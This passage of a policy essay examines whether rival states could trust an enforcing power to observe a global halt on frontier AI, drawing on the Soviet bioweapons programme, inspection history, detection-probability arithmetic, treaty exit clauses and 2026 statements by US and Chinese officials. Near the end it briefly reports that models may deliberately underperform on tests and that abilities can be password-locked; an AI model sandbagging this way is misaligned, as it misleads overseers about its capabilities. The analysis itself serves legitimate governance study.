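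The Soviet security services encouraged this view. All the scientists from the secret laboratories whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings where they were told that the United States still had an offensive programme. Some found the briefings crude, but military planners may have believed them. The usual story was that the American government had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. This theory was convenient because it meant that closing a military laboratory was not evidence that the work had stopped.

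People at the top of the Soviet system probably knew that the American programme had ended. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen raw reports showing this. Alibek concluded something similar, because some of the best spies in the world had found no real evidence of a programme. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never identified a site in the United States where the work was supposedly going on.

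Several people had reasons to encourage the suspicion. General Yefim Smirnov, who directed the military side of the programme, had colleagues who thought biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones. The American decision may have strengthened their case. Zilinskas suggests Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had lied and were using new genetic techniques to make better weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics, which the state had suppressed for decades. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but that one weapon would get full support.

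The FBI and the US Army made matters worse. Since 1965 they had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. An enforcing power would have to control its intelligence agencies at least as carefully as its laboratories, since an agency might undermine a true promise without the president's knowledge.

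Historians are unsure how much harm the false messages did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their book that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since the messages may have convinced some people without changing the leadership's decision.

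Public accusations are also a poor guide to what Soviet leaders thought. From 1949, the Soviet Union falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. Central Committee documents from 1953 describe the Korean War charges as fraudulent, according to a 2013 University of Maryland presentation.

Even if Soviet leaders had fully believed Nixon's promise, that might not have helped. If they were sure the Americans had stopped, they also knew a secret programme would give them a weapon their main opponent was no longer developing. Leonid Brezhnev is said to have told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would cooperate with the West for a while but continue its massive military programmes, to gain the upper hand by the mid-1980s. A believable promise from an enforcing power removes one excuse for cheating, but it makes a secret lead more valuable to a rival that wants one. The enforcing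 power would therefore still need good inspections of everyone else.

### Eighteen years without a defector

American and British intelligence agencies were slow to establish what the Soviet Union was doing. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made them suspicious, and by the mid-1980s they had collected a good deal of evidence. But governments took the problem seriously only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He was the first to defect from the programme, almost eighteen years after its expansion began.

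That is discouraging for anyone who hopes whistleblowers will expose a secret AI project. In the earlier whistleblower example, each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project in a given year. Alibek says the Soviet programme had two thousand specialists in anthrax alone. At that rate, two of them should have exposed it every year. If two thousand people worked there throughout and only one defected in eighteen years, the real rate was about one in 36,000 a year. For a project with 500 people, the chance of a leak over five years would be about 7% instead of 92%.

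The Soviet case suggests that a closed society with strict secrecy can hide even a very large programme for a long time. But one defector is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and an American project would probably leak sooner, because Soviet citizens could not easily leave the country or speak to a journalist. AI projects also leave physical evidence that a germ laboratory does not, since large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

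Soviet leaders kept lying after Pasechnik defected. Documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the foreign ministry suggested sharing a little information with the Americans in January 1990. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict earlier claims that the country had never had biological weapons. In May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Officials then helped the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, prepare for a meeting with his American counterpart. His talking points included a flat denial that the country had any biological weapons.

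Leitenberg concludes from Politburo documents that Gorbachev certainly knew about the illegal programme while he was denying it. But military officials regularly lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. A rival should therefore be wary of personal assurances from an enforcing power's leader. Even an honest president may not know what a secret programme is doing, and one who finds out may decide that admitting it would do too much damage.

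### What the inspectors saw

Under American and British pressure, Gorbachev agreed to let a joint team visit Biopreparat. In January 1991, fifteen visitors went to four of its roughly forty facilities. The military's own sites stayed closed.

Alibek, one of the hosts, describes how his side tried to waste the visitors' time. The bus driver went slowly, and the directors gave long speeches and lunches with plenty of vodka and cognac. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the director warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine, although staff had just disinfected the whole place. When the British team leader asked to see inside a locked room, his guide claimed to have lost the key and then said the light bulb had gone. The team leader took out a torch, and the guide tried to grab it. Once the torch was on, the team leader saw walls pitted by explosions,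 which the guide blamed on workmen with hammers.

The British weapons inspector David Kelly (2002) explains in *Verification Yearbook 2002* that the long negotiations before the visit had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The Western experts still left more suspicious than they had come, because the excuses were poor and the equipment made little sense for civilian research. Inspectors can catch a careless cheater without complete access, but a state that prepares better stories or moves its equipment in time might be much harder to catch.

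In December 1991, thirteen Soviet scientists, officers, diplomats and spies made a return visit to four American sites. Before they left Moscow, military intelligence showed them satellite photographs of suspicious buildings, and Biopreparat's director told one of them to bring back evidence that the Americans were making weapons, whatever he saw. The table is based on Alibek's account of the trip.

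| Site | What looked suspicious | What the visitors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Detrick, Maryland | A round building that resembled a test chamber | A store of salt for icy roads, and two anthrax specialists in the laboratories |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | A layout like that of a Soviet weapons plant, with thick walls and loose roofs | Rusty doors, flaking paint, no animals and about a dozen technicians |
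| Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas | Satellite evidence of "weapons containers" and large tanks for treating waste | Thick dust, a notebook from 1973 and scientists doing transplant research on mice |
| Salk Institute, Pennsylvania | A supplier of vaccines to the US military | A vaccine laboratory with no sign of weapons work |

One Soviet colonel tasted the salt to make sure. Another officer climbed onto a laboratory bench and started removing ceiling tiles, and a third stopped the bus to climb a water tower.

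The visitors disagreed about what this meant. The Americans answered every question easily, which at first made Alibek more suspicious, because he knew how carefully his own staff had rehearsed. The Americans had rehearsed too. At Fort Detrick, the deputy commander had split his managers into two groups, and one had practised answering hostile questions from the other. By the time they reached Arkansas, Alibek was convinced that the American programme was over. The scientist beside him agreed, but the military officers did not.

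Dust and rust persuaded Alibek because they were hard to fake and would have taken years to build up. But the same old buildings also gave his superiors material for an accusation. The visitors had seen bunkers, fermenters and derelict weapon-filling machines, all left over from before 1969, as well as test ranges that still worked. Kelly reports that the Soviet side claimed the United States had a "mothballed" capability it could revive, and he considers this an obvious attempt to match Western complaints about the Soviet programme. An enforcing power that kept its idle data centres would face the same accusation, with more justification, because an idle AI chip is much easier to restart than a rusty fermenter.

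The delegation wrote a ten-page report. Biopreparat's director and one of his staff then attached a summary claiming that the visit had proved that America had a weapons programme. Military officials sent it to the Kremlin and recommended that Russia continue its own offensive research. Alibek, the senior Biopreparat official on the trip, thought the summary's claim was false.

Alibek is not a neutral witness, because he had directed the Soviet concealment effort since 1988 and wrote his memoir after defecting to the United States. But Kelly's account confirms the four sites and much of what was there. It also supports Alibek's view that the Soviet conclusion did not follow from the evidence.

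The United States had kept its promise for more than twenty years by then, but the summary shows that keeping a promise and admitting inspectors may not be enough to be believed. An inspected state can do little about officials on the other side who need it to be guilty. It might have more success if several countries sent inspectors and each published its own findings, because no single official could then rewrite them all.

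### Why the visits stopped

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and signed a decree in April to ban it. In September Russia, the United States and Britain reached the Trilateral Agreement, which allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The three countries also planned to exchange scientists and share information about their past programmes, but only the visits took place.

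Western teams visited three new Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 and went back to Obolensk. At all three new sites they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as aerosol test chambers and space for machines that fill weapons. The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a site. Some of the facilities shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, and the Russians would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up one of their four choices. An inspector of data centres could easily face the same problem if several companies and a government agency rented space in one complex.

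When Russian inspectors returned to the United States in February 1994, two of the three sites they visited belonged to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was worried about its trade secrets and let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. At its plant in Vigo, Indiana, they found 1940s equipment for growing anthrax and filling weapons, which had been left in place because of the cost of removing it. In Britain the inspectors visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which Russia suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. With help from advisers from two government departments, it gave the inspectors the access they wanted and satisfied them that it had done nothing wrong.

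Kelly thinks the visits to Pfizer probably didn't harm the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry for years. AI companies would have more to lose, because an inspector who copied a model would leave with the entire product. Even if an enforcing power's government sincerely wanted inspections, it might still have to overcome resistance from its own businesses.

The parties had not even settled whether Russia should receive as many visits as the United States alone or as many as the United States and Britain together. The West had far more Russian sites to worry about, so equal numbers of visits could not give equal assurance. At four sites a round, inspectors would have needed ten rounds to see forty Russian facilities. In a transcript from the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), the American scientist David Franz recalled haggling in Moscow in October 1994 over how many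 laboratories each side could see and what it could cover up. He thought both sides would have done better if the American side had brought more scientists and tried less hard to force confessions.

Russia's military laboratories were the main obstacle. The United States and Britain gave Russia confidential accounts of their old offensive programmes, but Russia did not do the same and refused to let foreign inspectors into its military sites. The negotiations ended in 1996 without a result. Three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, when Leitenberg testified to Congress.

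### The American projects revealed in 2001

By 2001 negotiators had spent six years on a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. That summer the George W. Bush administration rejected it. Few governments had expected the United States to reject both the draft and the format of the talks, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*.

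A few weeks later, on 4 September, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed that the United States had been running secret biological projects for several years. The work copied the main steps that a hostile state or a terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal, and officials said the aim was to understand the threat. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to “The Invisible Enemy* lists three parts:

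- The Pentagon had drawn up plans to reproduce a genetically engineered Russian strain of anthrax, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.
- The government had built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy. It apparently planned to make only harmless substitutes there, to see how easily others could make the real thing.
- The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet that it feared was for sale abroad.

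An American official called the work "purely defensive" and insisted that the country was honouring the treaty, according to the Acronym Institute (2001). Many experts thought the projects broke the treaty's spirit, if not its wording. The treaty allows defensive research, so their legality depended largely on what the United States intended, which a foreign inspector could not have determined by examining a factory in the desert.

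The secrecy did as much damage as the work itself. If the United States had told other countries about the Nevada factory beforehand and invited them to see it, they could have confirmed that it was small and made harmless material. Instead they learned about it from a newspaper, just after the United States had refused a system of declarations. The Times of London reported that some people now saw the projects as one reason for the refusal, because the protocol would have required the United States to disclose whether and where it was doing defensive research.

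Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that few governments were willing to protest. The attacks of 11 September, a week after the story broke, may explain some of the silence. But the episode also fits the earlier worry that other countries may be slow to punish a powerful state, especially one that many of them depend on for protection.

The supervised "shadow" AI project described earlier would be as hard to distinguish from forbidden work as the Nevada factory was. The risk was limited in the biological case because the United States did not need germ weapons to watch other countries for them. But an enforcing power that used AI to police a halt would have a practical use for whatever its test project produced, so its claim that the work was purely defensive would be even harder to assess.

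Russia has not dropped its accusations. In June 2022 it formally complained about biological laboratories in Ukraine and asked the United States and Ukraine to explain them, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). The complaint led to a consultative meeting in Geneva, where American diplomats again answered charges about biological weapons, more than fifty years after Nixon's announcement. It was only the second such meeting since the convention came into force. The first followed a Cuban allegation in 1997 that an American plane had released insect pests over the island.

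## Why might rivals stay suspicious when every check comes back clean?

If the enforcing power opens every site that foreign inspectors ask to see and they find nothing wrong, its rival should be less suspicious. How much less depends on what the inspectors could have missed. The rival will also have worries that no inspector can address, such as the enforcing power's right to leave the agreement.

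### How much a clean search proves

Suppose the rival starts out believing there is a 30% chance of a secret AI programme. Out of 1,000 equally likely cases, 300 would have a programme and 700 would not. Inspectors then run a search that would find a programme 80% of the time if one existed. The search would expose 240 of the 300 programmes, so if it finds nothing, 60 cases with a programme remain alongside the 700 without. The chance of a programme falls to 60/760, or about 8%.

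A second search of the same quality would bring the chance of a programme below 2%, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But suppose that a third of the programmes the rival has in mind are of a kind the search cannot detect. In 100 of the 300 cases with a programme, inspectors will find nothing however often they look. Even after they rule out the other 200, 100 of the remaining 800 cases have a programme, so the chance is still 12.5%.

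| Clean searches | Chance of a programme if the search could find any kind | Chance if a third of the possibilities are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 12.5% |

If h is the rival's starting estimate and b is the part of it that the search cannot see, the chance can never fall below

b / (b + 1 − h)

Only a different kind of search can lower that limit, however often inspectors repeat their visits. If a new sensor could reliably detect half of the invisible programmes and found none, the limit would drop to 50/750, or about 7%.

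An enforcing power that knew what inspectors could see would hide its programme in their blind spot, whereas the example leaves this to chance. If the rival thinks the programme would be hidden there in 270 of the 300 cases, clean searches can never bring its estimate of the chance of a secret programme below about 28%, so they hardly matter.

A rival's initial estimate of the chance that the enforcing power is cheating also matters. If inspections can't detect a third of the possible cheating, clean checks can lower an estimate of 10% to about 4%, but they can't lower an estimate of 60% below 33%. Two governments could read the same inspection reports honestly and still disagree about whether the enforcing power was likely to be cheating.

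### What the inspectors might miss

Nobody knows how much the checks miss. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million AI chips to stay untraced, which sets a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster.

A large cluster would need a lot of electricity, which might show up in grid records unless the site generated its own. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW. They point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with military reactors might be able to power a large data centre off the grid. Instruments that detect digging could reveal an underground site, but might not distinguish a data centre from other tunnels.

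A state might also hide a data centre underwater. Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors would struggle to find one if its operators kept the secret well. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated how detectable these sites would be, and it was unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale that frontier training needs. Research on detecting their heat and sound could give inspectors a way to find them, or show that they were never practical.

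Governments could also test their search methods before relying on them, for example by building mock hidden sites and seeing whether inspectors find them. Daley recommends tests with agreed assumptions about the cheater, independent replication and stated margins of error. A panel that both sides trusted could publish only its conclusions and keep the methods secret, so that the results didn't help cheaters avoid detection. A rival could then base its calculation on a measured detection rate instead of a guess.

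However, more inspection could also feed suspicion, as Daley describes. An inspected state worries that harmless-looking records will reveal something valuable, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, and that better AI might extract more from the same records ten years later. It therefore hands over less, which makes its compliance harder to confirm. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that uncertainty to demand more access, and the inspected state becomes more worried about spying. The agreement can collapse this way even if both sides act reasonably at every step.

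### A lawful way out

A government that can leave the halt openly has no need to cheat. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that an agreement capping the computing used to train AI last five years, with an optional two-year extension, and allow members to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke's main reason for an exit is the danger from countries outside the agreement. If one of them acquired enough chips to match the leaders and began to build a data centre, members would need time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale will take twelve. Finke chose a notice period to match the shorter time. It is also shorter than the notice in most of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites.

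A rival with no working data centre would worry about those building times. Suppose the enforcing power has 100,000 H100s ready, gives notice on 1 January and may start training on 1 May. If the rival starts building on the day it hears the news, it finishes on 1 May if it matches the fastest construction so far, or the following January if it needs twelve months. In those eight extra months, the enforcing power could complete eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

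A rival that had kept its own data centres running could start training on the same day. China would be in this position under the MIRI draft, which lets both countries keep their chips, but most third countries would not. The draft would also require a departing state to dismantle or move its large clusters.

Even between the United States and China, the enforcing power might have the shortest breakout time. If it ran enforcement AI throughout the halt, its engineers would have stayed in practice while many researchers elsewhere had moved to other work. It would also restart from a better position. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and a halt that everyone obeyed would preserve that lead. A clean inspection would confirm that the lead had not grown, but that would do little to reassure the country behind.

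A fixed end date causes similar trouble. Finke warns that developers confident a fixed-term agreement would lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. Hiring staff, planning sites and collecting training data might all be legal.

A treaty without an exit clause would not completely solve the problem, because Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw when circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify, but suggests one likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. An enforcing power would be well placed to make that argument, because its own intelligence agencies would supply much of the evidence.

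Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that takes away too much of their freedom. A generous exit clause could therefore make secret cheating less tempting and open withdrawal easier. The rival would have less reason to suspect a hidden data centre, but it could never be confident of the enforcer's restraint much beyond the notice period.

### America's record of leaving agreements

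If the United States were the enforcing power, its rivals would look at how it treated earlier agreements. The closest precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each gave up a possible military advantage, and the limits covered future technology as well as existing systems. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

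The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. A future president could give almost the same reason for leaving an AI halt, arguing, perhaps correctly, that an agreement with China was preventing the country from defending itself against somebody else. Rivals would have no defence against this, because the United States would have obeyed every rule until the day it left.

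The United States has twice used the exit clause of the Paris Agreement on climate change, though this is a weaker precedent because the agreement concerns emissions rather than weapons. It announced in 2017 that it would leave, and gave formal notice in November 2019, as soon as the three-year minimum was over. It left a year later, soon rejoined, and gave notice again in 2025, as governments with different aims took office. Finke found that no other party had used the clause.

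Other countries have left agreements too. Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia suspended participation in New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of not complying with it. The American record is a reason for concern, but it does not show that another enforcing power would be more dependable.

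The United States announced each of these exits, so they are evidence about open withdrawal rather than secret cheating. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. A rival might reasonably prefer an enforcing power that leaves openly to one that stays and lies, but only if the rival kept enough capability to act on the warning.

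### Models that outsiders have never seen

For several years, anyone could judge how good American AI was by trying the latest public models, but that has become less reliable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for securing their software, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Epoch AI later judged that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Finke estimates that the American lead over China is the same length, though the two figures measure different things.

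Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, with added safeguards, so outsiders did not wait long. But by December the company again had internal models more capable than its best public one. Withholding a dangerous model may be the responsible choice, but Chinese officials would struggle to distinguish it from saving the best tools for the American government and its friends.

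When no surprising new model appears, how much a rival can infer depends on how likely companies would be to reveal one. A rival might initially think there is a 30% chance that an unusually powerful American model exists. If companies would reveal such a model 90% of the time, a long silence should reduce the rival's estimate to about 4%. If they would reveal it only 10% of the time, the same silence should reduce the estimate only to about 28%.

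This matters most at the beginning of a halt, when the two sides have to agree on what each already has. A model left off the initial list would also confuse later investigations. Suppose three years into the halt, the enforcing power's cyber agents suddenly got much better at breaking into suspicious networks. Its rival might suspect illegal training, and the enforcing power could reply that it had started using an old model it had never announced. A complete confidential list, with a hash of each model's weights, would prevent that excuse, but the rival would still have to trust that nothing was missing from the list.

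In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether this kind of uncertainty is the greatest danger. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which states do not know how close their rivals are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most important tasks. Kreps therefore thinks faster, more open progress might be more stable. Brundage replies that the speed of the race is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

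A halt would end the race that worries Brundage, but it could greatly prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps. If nobody may publish a better model for twenty years, governments will have to estimate one another's abilities from inspections and intelligence alone. Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if they are wrong. A leader who feared that the enforcing power was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike might attack, even if no such ability existed.

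### What Chinese and American officials say

No government has proposed an American-enforced halt, so neither side has said publicly how far it would trust the other to keep one. But in September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, and the reactions give some idea of what each side suspects.

On 14 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quotes two Chinese experts who were more direct about American motives. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said of American companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a senior researcher on international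 trade, said that the United States always assumed other countries would do to it what it would do to them.

Qi's article appeared in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which had a strong motive to choose experts who would say this. Chinese companies would also lose from a slowdown if they were catching up, and Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. But the suspicion had some basis. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose letter had set off the debate, had also urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China. The letter called for action against Chinese laboratories that he accused of distillation, or training a model on the output of someone else's.

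Chinese officials acknowledged the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security had published an essay that same weekend on six AI risks, including a threat to the political regime. At the end of the month Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). But on 2 December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "because of one concern or another".

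American leaders have openly said they want to stay ahead. On 26 September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not put "brakes" on AI, and that people who wanted to were trying to stop American progress. He also rejected combining efforts with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

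American officials also accuse China of misconduct, but not of planning to break a halt. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said were being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. In April the US government accused China over the intellectual property of American AI laboratories. Guo called those claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

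These statements were partly aimed at domestic audiences, and the Soviet biological programme showed that public accusations can be a poor guide to private beliefs. Still, Trump's remarks are harder for a rival to discount than a speculative theory about American motives, because they match the government's efforts to restrict China's access to chips. If a later president promised to stop AI development everywhere, including at home, Beijing would want to know why American policy had changed so completely.

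The Harvard fellow Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that China would have every reason to abandon a pause if it believed American laboratories were secretly advancing, and Washington would reason the same way about China.

### When the objection is to dominance itself

Better evidence could reduce some of a rival's doubts. Other doubts are about the position that the halt gives the enforcing state, and would remain even with perfect evidence that the state was observing the halt itself.

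| What worries the rival | What could reduce the worry | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden data centre | New kinds of search, tested on mock hidden sites | Sites that no known method can find |
| An undeclared model | A complete list with hashes when the halt begins | Models missing from the list |
| A sudden withdrawal | Inspections showing that both sides would need equally long to restart | The legal right to leave |
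| One state deciding who may build AI | No inspection of that state | The whole objection |

Even if a rival were certain that the enforcing power had no secret programme, the rival's laboratories would still need that power's permission to train a large model. The enforcing power would also keep whatever technical lead it had when the halt began, and in the most extreme arrangement it could destroy other countries' data centres while nobody could destroy its own.

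Inspecting data centres in Texas would not answer some of China's public objections. On 5 June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

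Nuclear weapons show how long a dispute like this can last. Finke notes that 95 states have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which aims at complete disarmament, but that no state with nuclear weapons has joined. The disagreement is over whether a few states should have these weapons at all, not over whether inspectors failed to uncover them.

Fearon, in his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with enormous advantages from AI could not safely invade a rival with a well-protected nuclear arsenal. If he is right, China and Russia have less to fear from an American enforcer's dominance than countries without nuclear weapons do. But an arsenal would not give China a say in which models its companies could train, and countries such as Brazil have no nuclear arsenal to protect them.

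Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a rival doubts the inspections or resents the enforcing power's position, because a resentful government may find it more convenient to complain about the inspections. Daley expects some demands for stricter AI verification to be attempts to kill an agreement, disguised as engineering requirements. Before the inspections begin, the enforcing power could ask its rival which results would satisfy it. A rival that refuses to say may simply be protecting its bargaining position. But if it names a test, sees the enforcing power pass and then demands a harder one without new evidence, more inspections will probably expose the enforcing power's secrets without winning the rival over.

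## How much do rivals need to believe?

A rival may never be certain that the enforcing power has stopped developing AI, but it might obey the halt anyway. It might have no choice, it might think the enforcing power's leaders are too afraid of superintelligence to cheat, or it might accept some risk of deception because the alternatives are worse.

### Compelling rivals without convincing them

A state strong enough to police everyone may not need anyone's trust. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft would already deny chips to countries that refused to join and let members sabotage forbidden projects. The team would also ban imports of those countries' AI services and prosecute people who helped with forbidden research there.

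This plan assumes that the United States and China are on the same side. If the United States enforced the halt alone, it would have to impose the same controls on China, which already has more than a million AI chips and is trying to make its own. Even much weaker states have resisted such pressure, as North Korea did when it built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions.

Coercion also works best against projects the enforcer can see. Interviewing researchers, placing auditors inside companies and carrying out inspections at a day's notice all require the other government's help. A government that obeys only out of fear has little reason to help. If it also believes the enforcer is cheating, it has a strong reason to start its own hidden project, perhaps in a friendly country that nobody monitors.

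The earlier inspection formula gives an idea of how much larger the penalty must be without this help. Suppose a secret lead is worth 100 to the rival. If its government cooperates and inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a project in time, a penalty of 25 is enough to deter it. If the enforcer has to rely on satellites and spies, and the chance falls to 40%, the penalty has to be 150, which is six times as severe, and the rival has to believe the threat.

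A state would need a large lead to make such threats. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States win the race to superintelligence and then oversee a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt this would work. Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. A rival might also attack the American project before it was finished. The winner would still have to want a safety regime, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

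Barnett and Scher list seven ways that an American national project seeking unilateral control could fail. For example, the United States might lose its lead or lose control of the AI. The AI might work but be unable to overcome another country's nuclear deterrent. The measures needed to control AI everywhere might be too intrusive to be politically possible, or a small group might use the technology to seize power at home. If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each failure, it would have about a 48% chance of avoiding all seven.

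The enforcer might not know how far ahead it was. Barnett and Scher point out that developers can lock a model's best abilities behind a password, and that models may deliberately do badly on tests. An enforcer that overestimated its lead could threaten a rival and then discover it could not carry out the threat.

The biggest problem is that the United States could gain this kind of superiority only by building the AI that the halt forbids. Its rivals would then be right to think it was not abstaining. An enforcer that really froze its AI could still coerce countries with few chips, but probably not the countries that worry it most.

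### Fear in place of trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that leaders who understood superintelligence would not want to cheat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence would be suicide, and that leaders who expected it to kill them and their children would "sincerely stick to a treaty" and help enforce it. They note that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because nobody would win a nuclear war.

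A simple calculation shows how much fear this takes. Suppose a secret project ends either in success, worth 100 to the enforcing power's leaders, or in a catastrophe that costs them 1,000. If r is the chance of catastrophe, the project is worth on average

100 × (1 − r) − 1,000 × r

This is zero when r is 100/1,100, or about 9%. If the leaders think the risk is higher than that, they lose on average by cheating, even if nobody catches them. If they think it is lower, fear still reduces the temptation, so weaker inspections can deter them. The last column below uses the earlier penalty of 10 for getting caught.

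| Leaders' estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Average value of finishing the project | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 91% |
| 5% | 45 | 82% |
| 8% | 12 | 55% |
| 10% | −10 | None |
| 20% | −120 | None |

The 9% figure depends on what leaders want. If they valued permanent dominance at 1,000, they would accept a risk of up to 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might gamble if it believed it had a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, but they still want monitoring and enforcement because some leaders may disagree.

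Strong enough fear could make trust unnecessary. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. The key quantity, C, is how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

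- If C is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state is willing to pause only if it expects the other to pause.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

In the example above, catastrophe is ten times as bad as success is good, so two such states would pause without trusting each other at all. If it were only five times as bad, each would need some confidence in the other.

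Judging by the model, a leading state may also be easier to restrain than one that is behind. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. Once C passed about 1, the leader would pause regardless of what its rival did, while the rival would keep racing until C reached about 3.7. But the leader gives up very little by pausing in this model, because the pause is temporary and it can still expect to win later. It would give up much more in a halt that lasted decades.

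### Knowing what the other side fears

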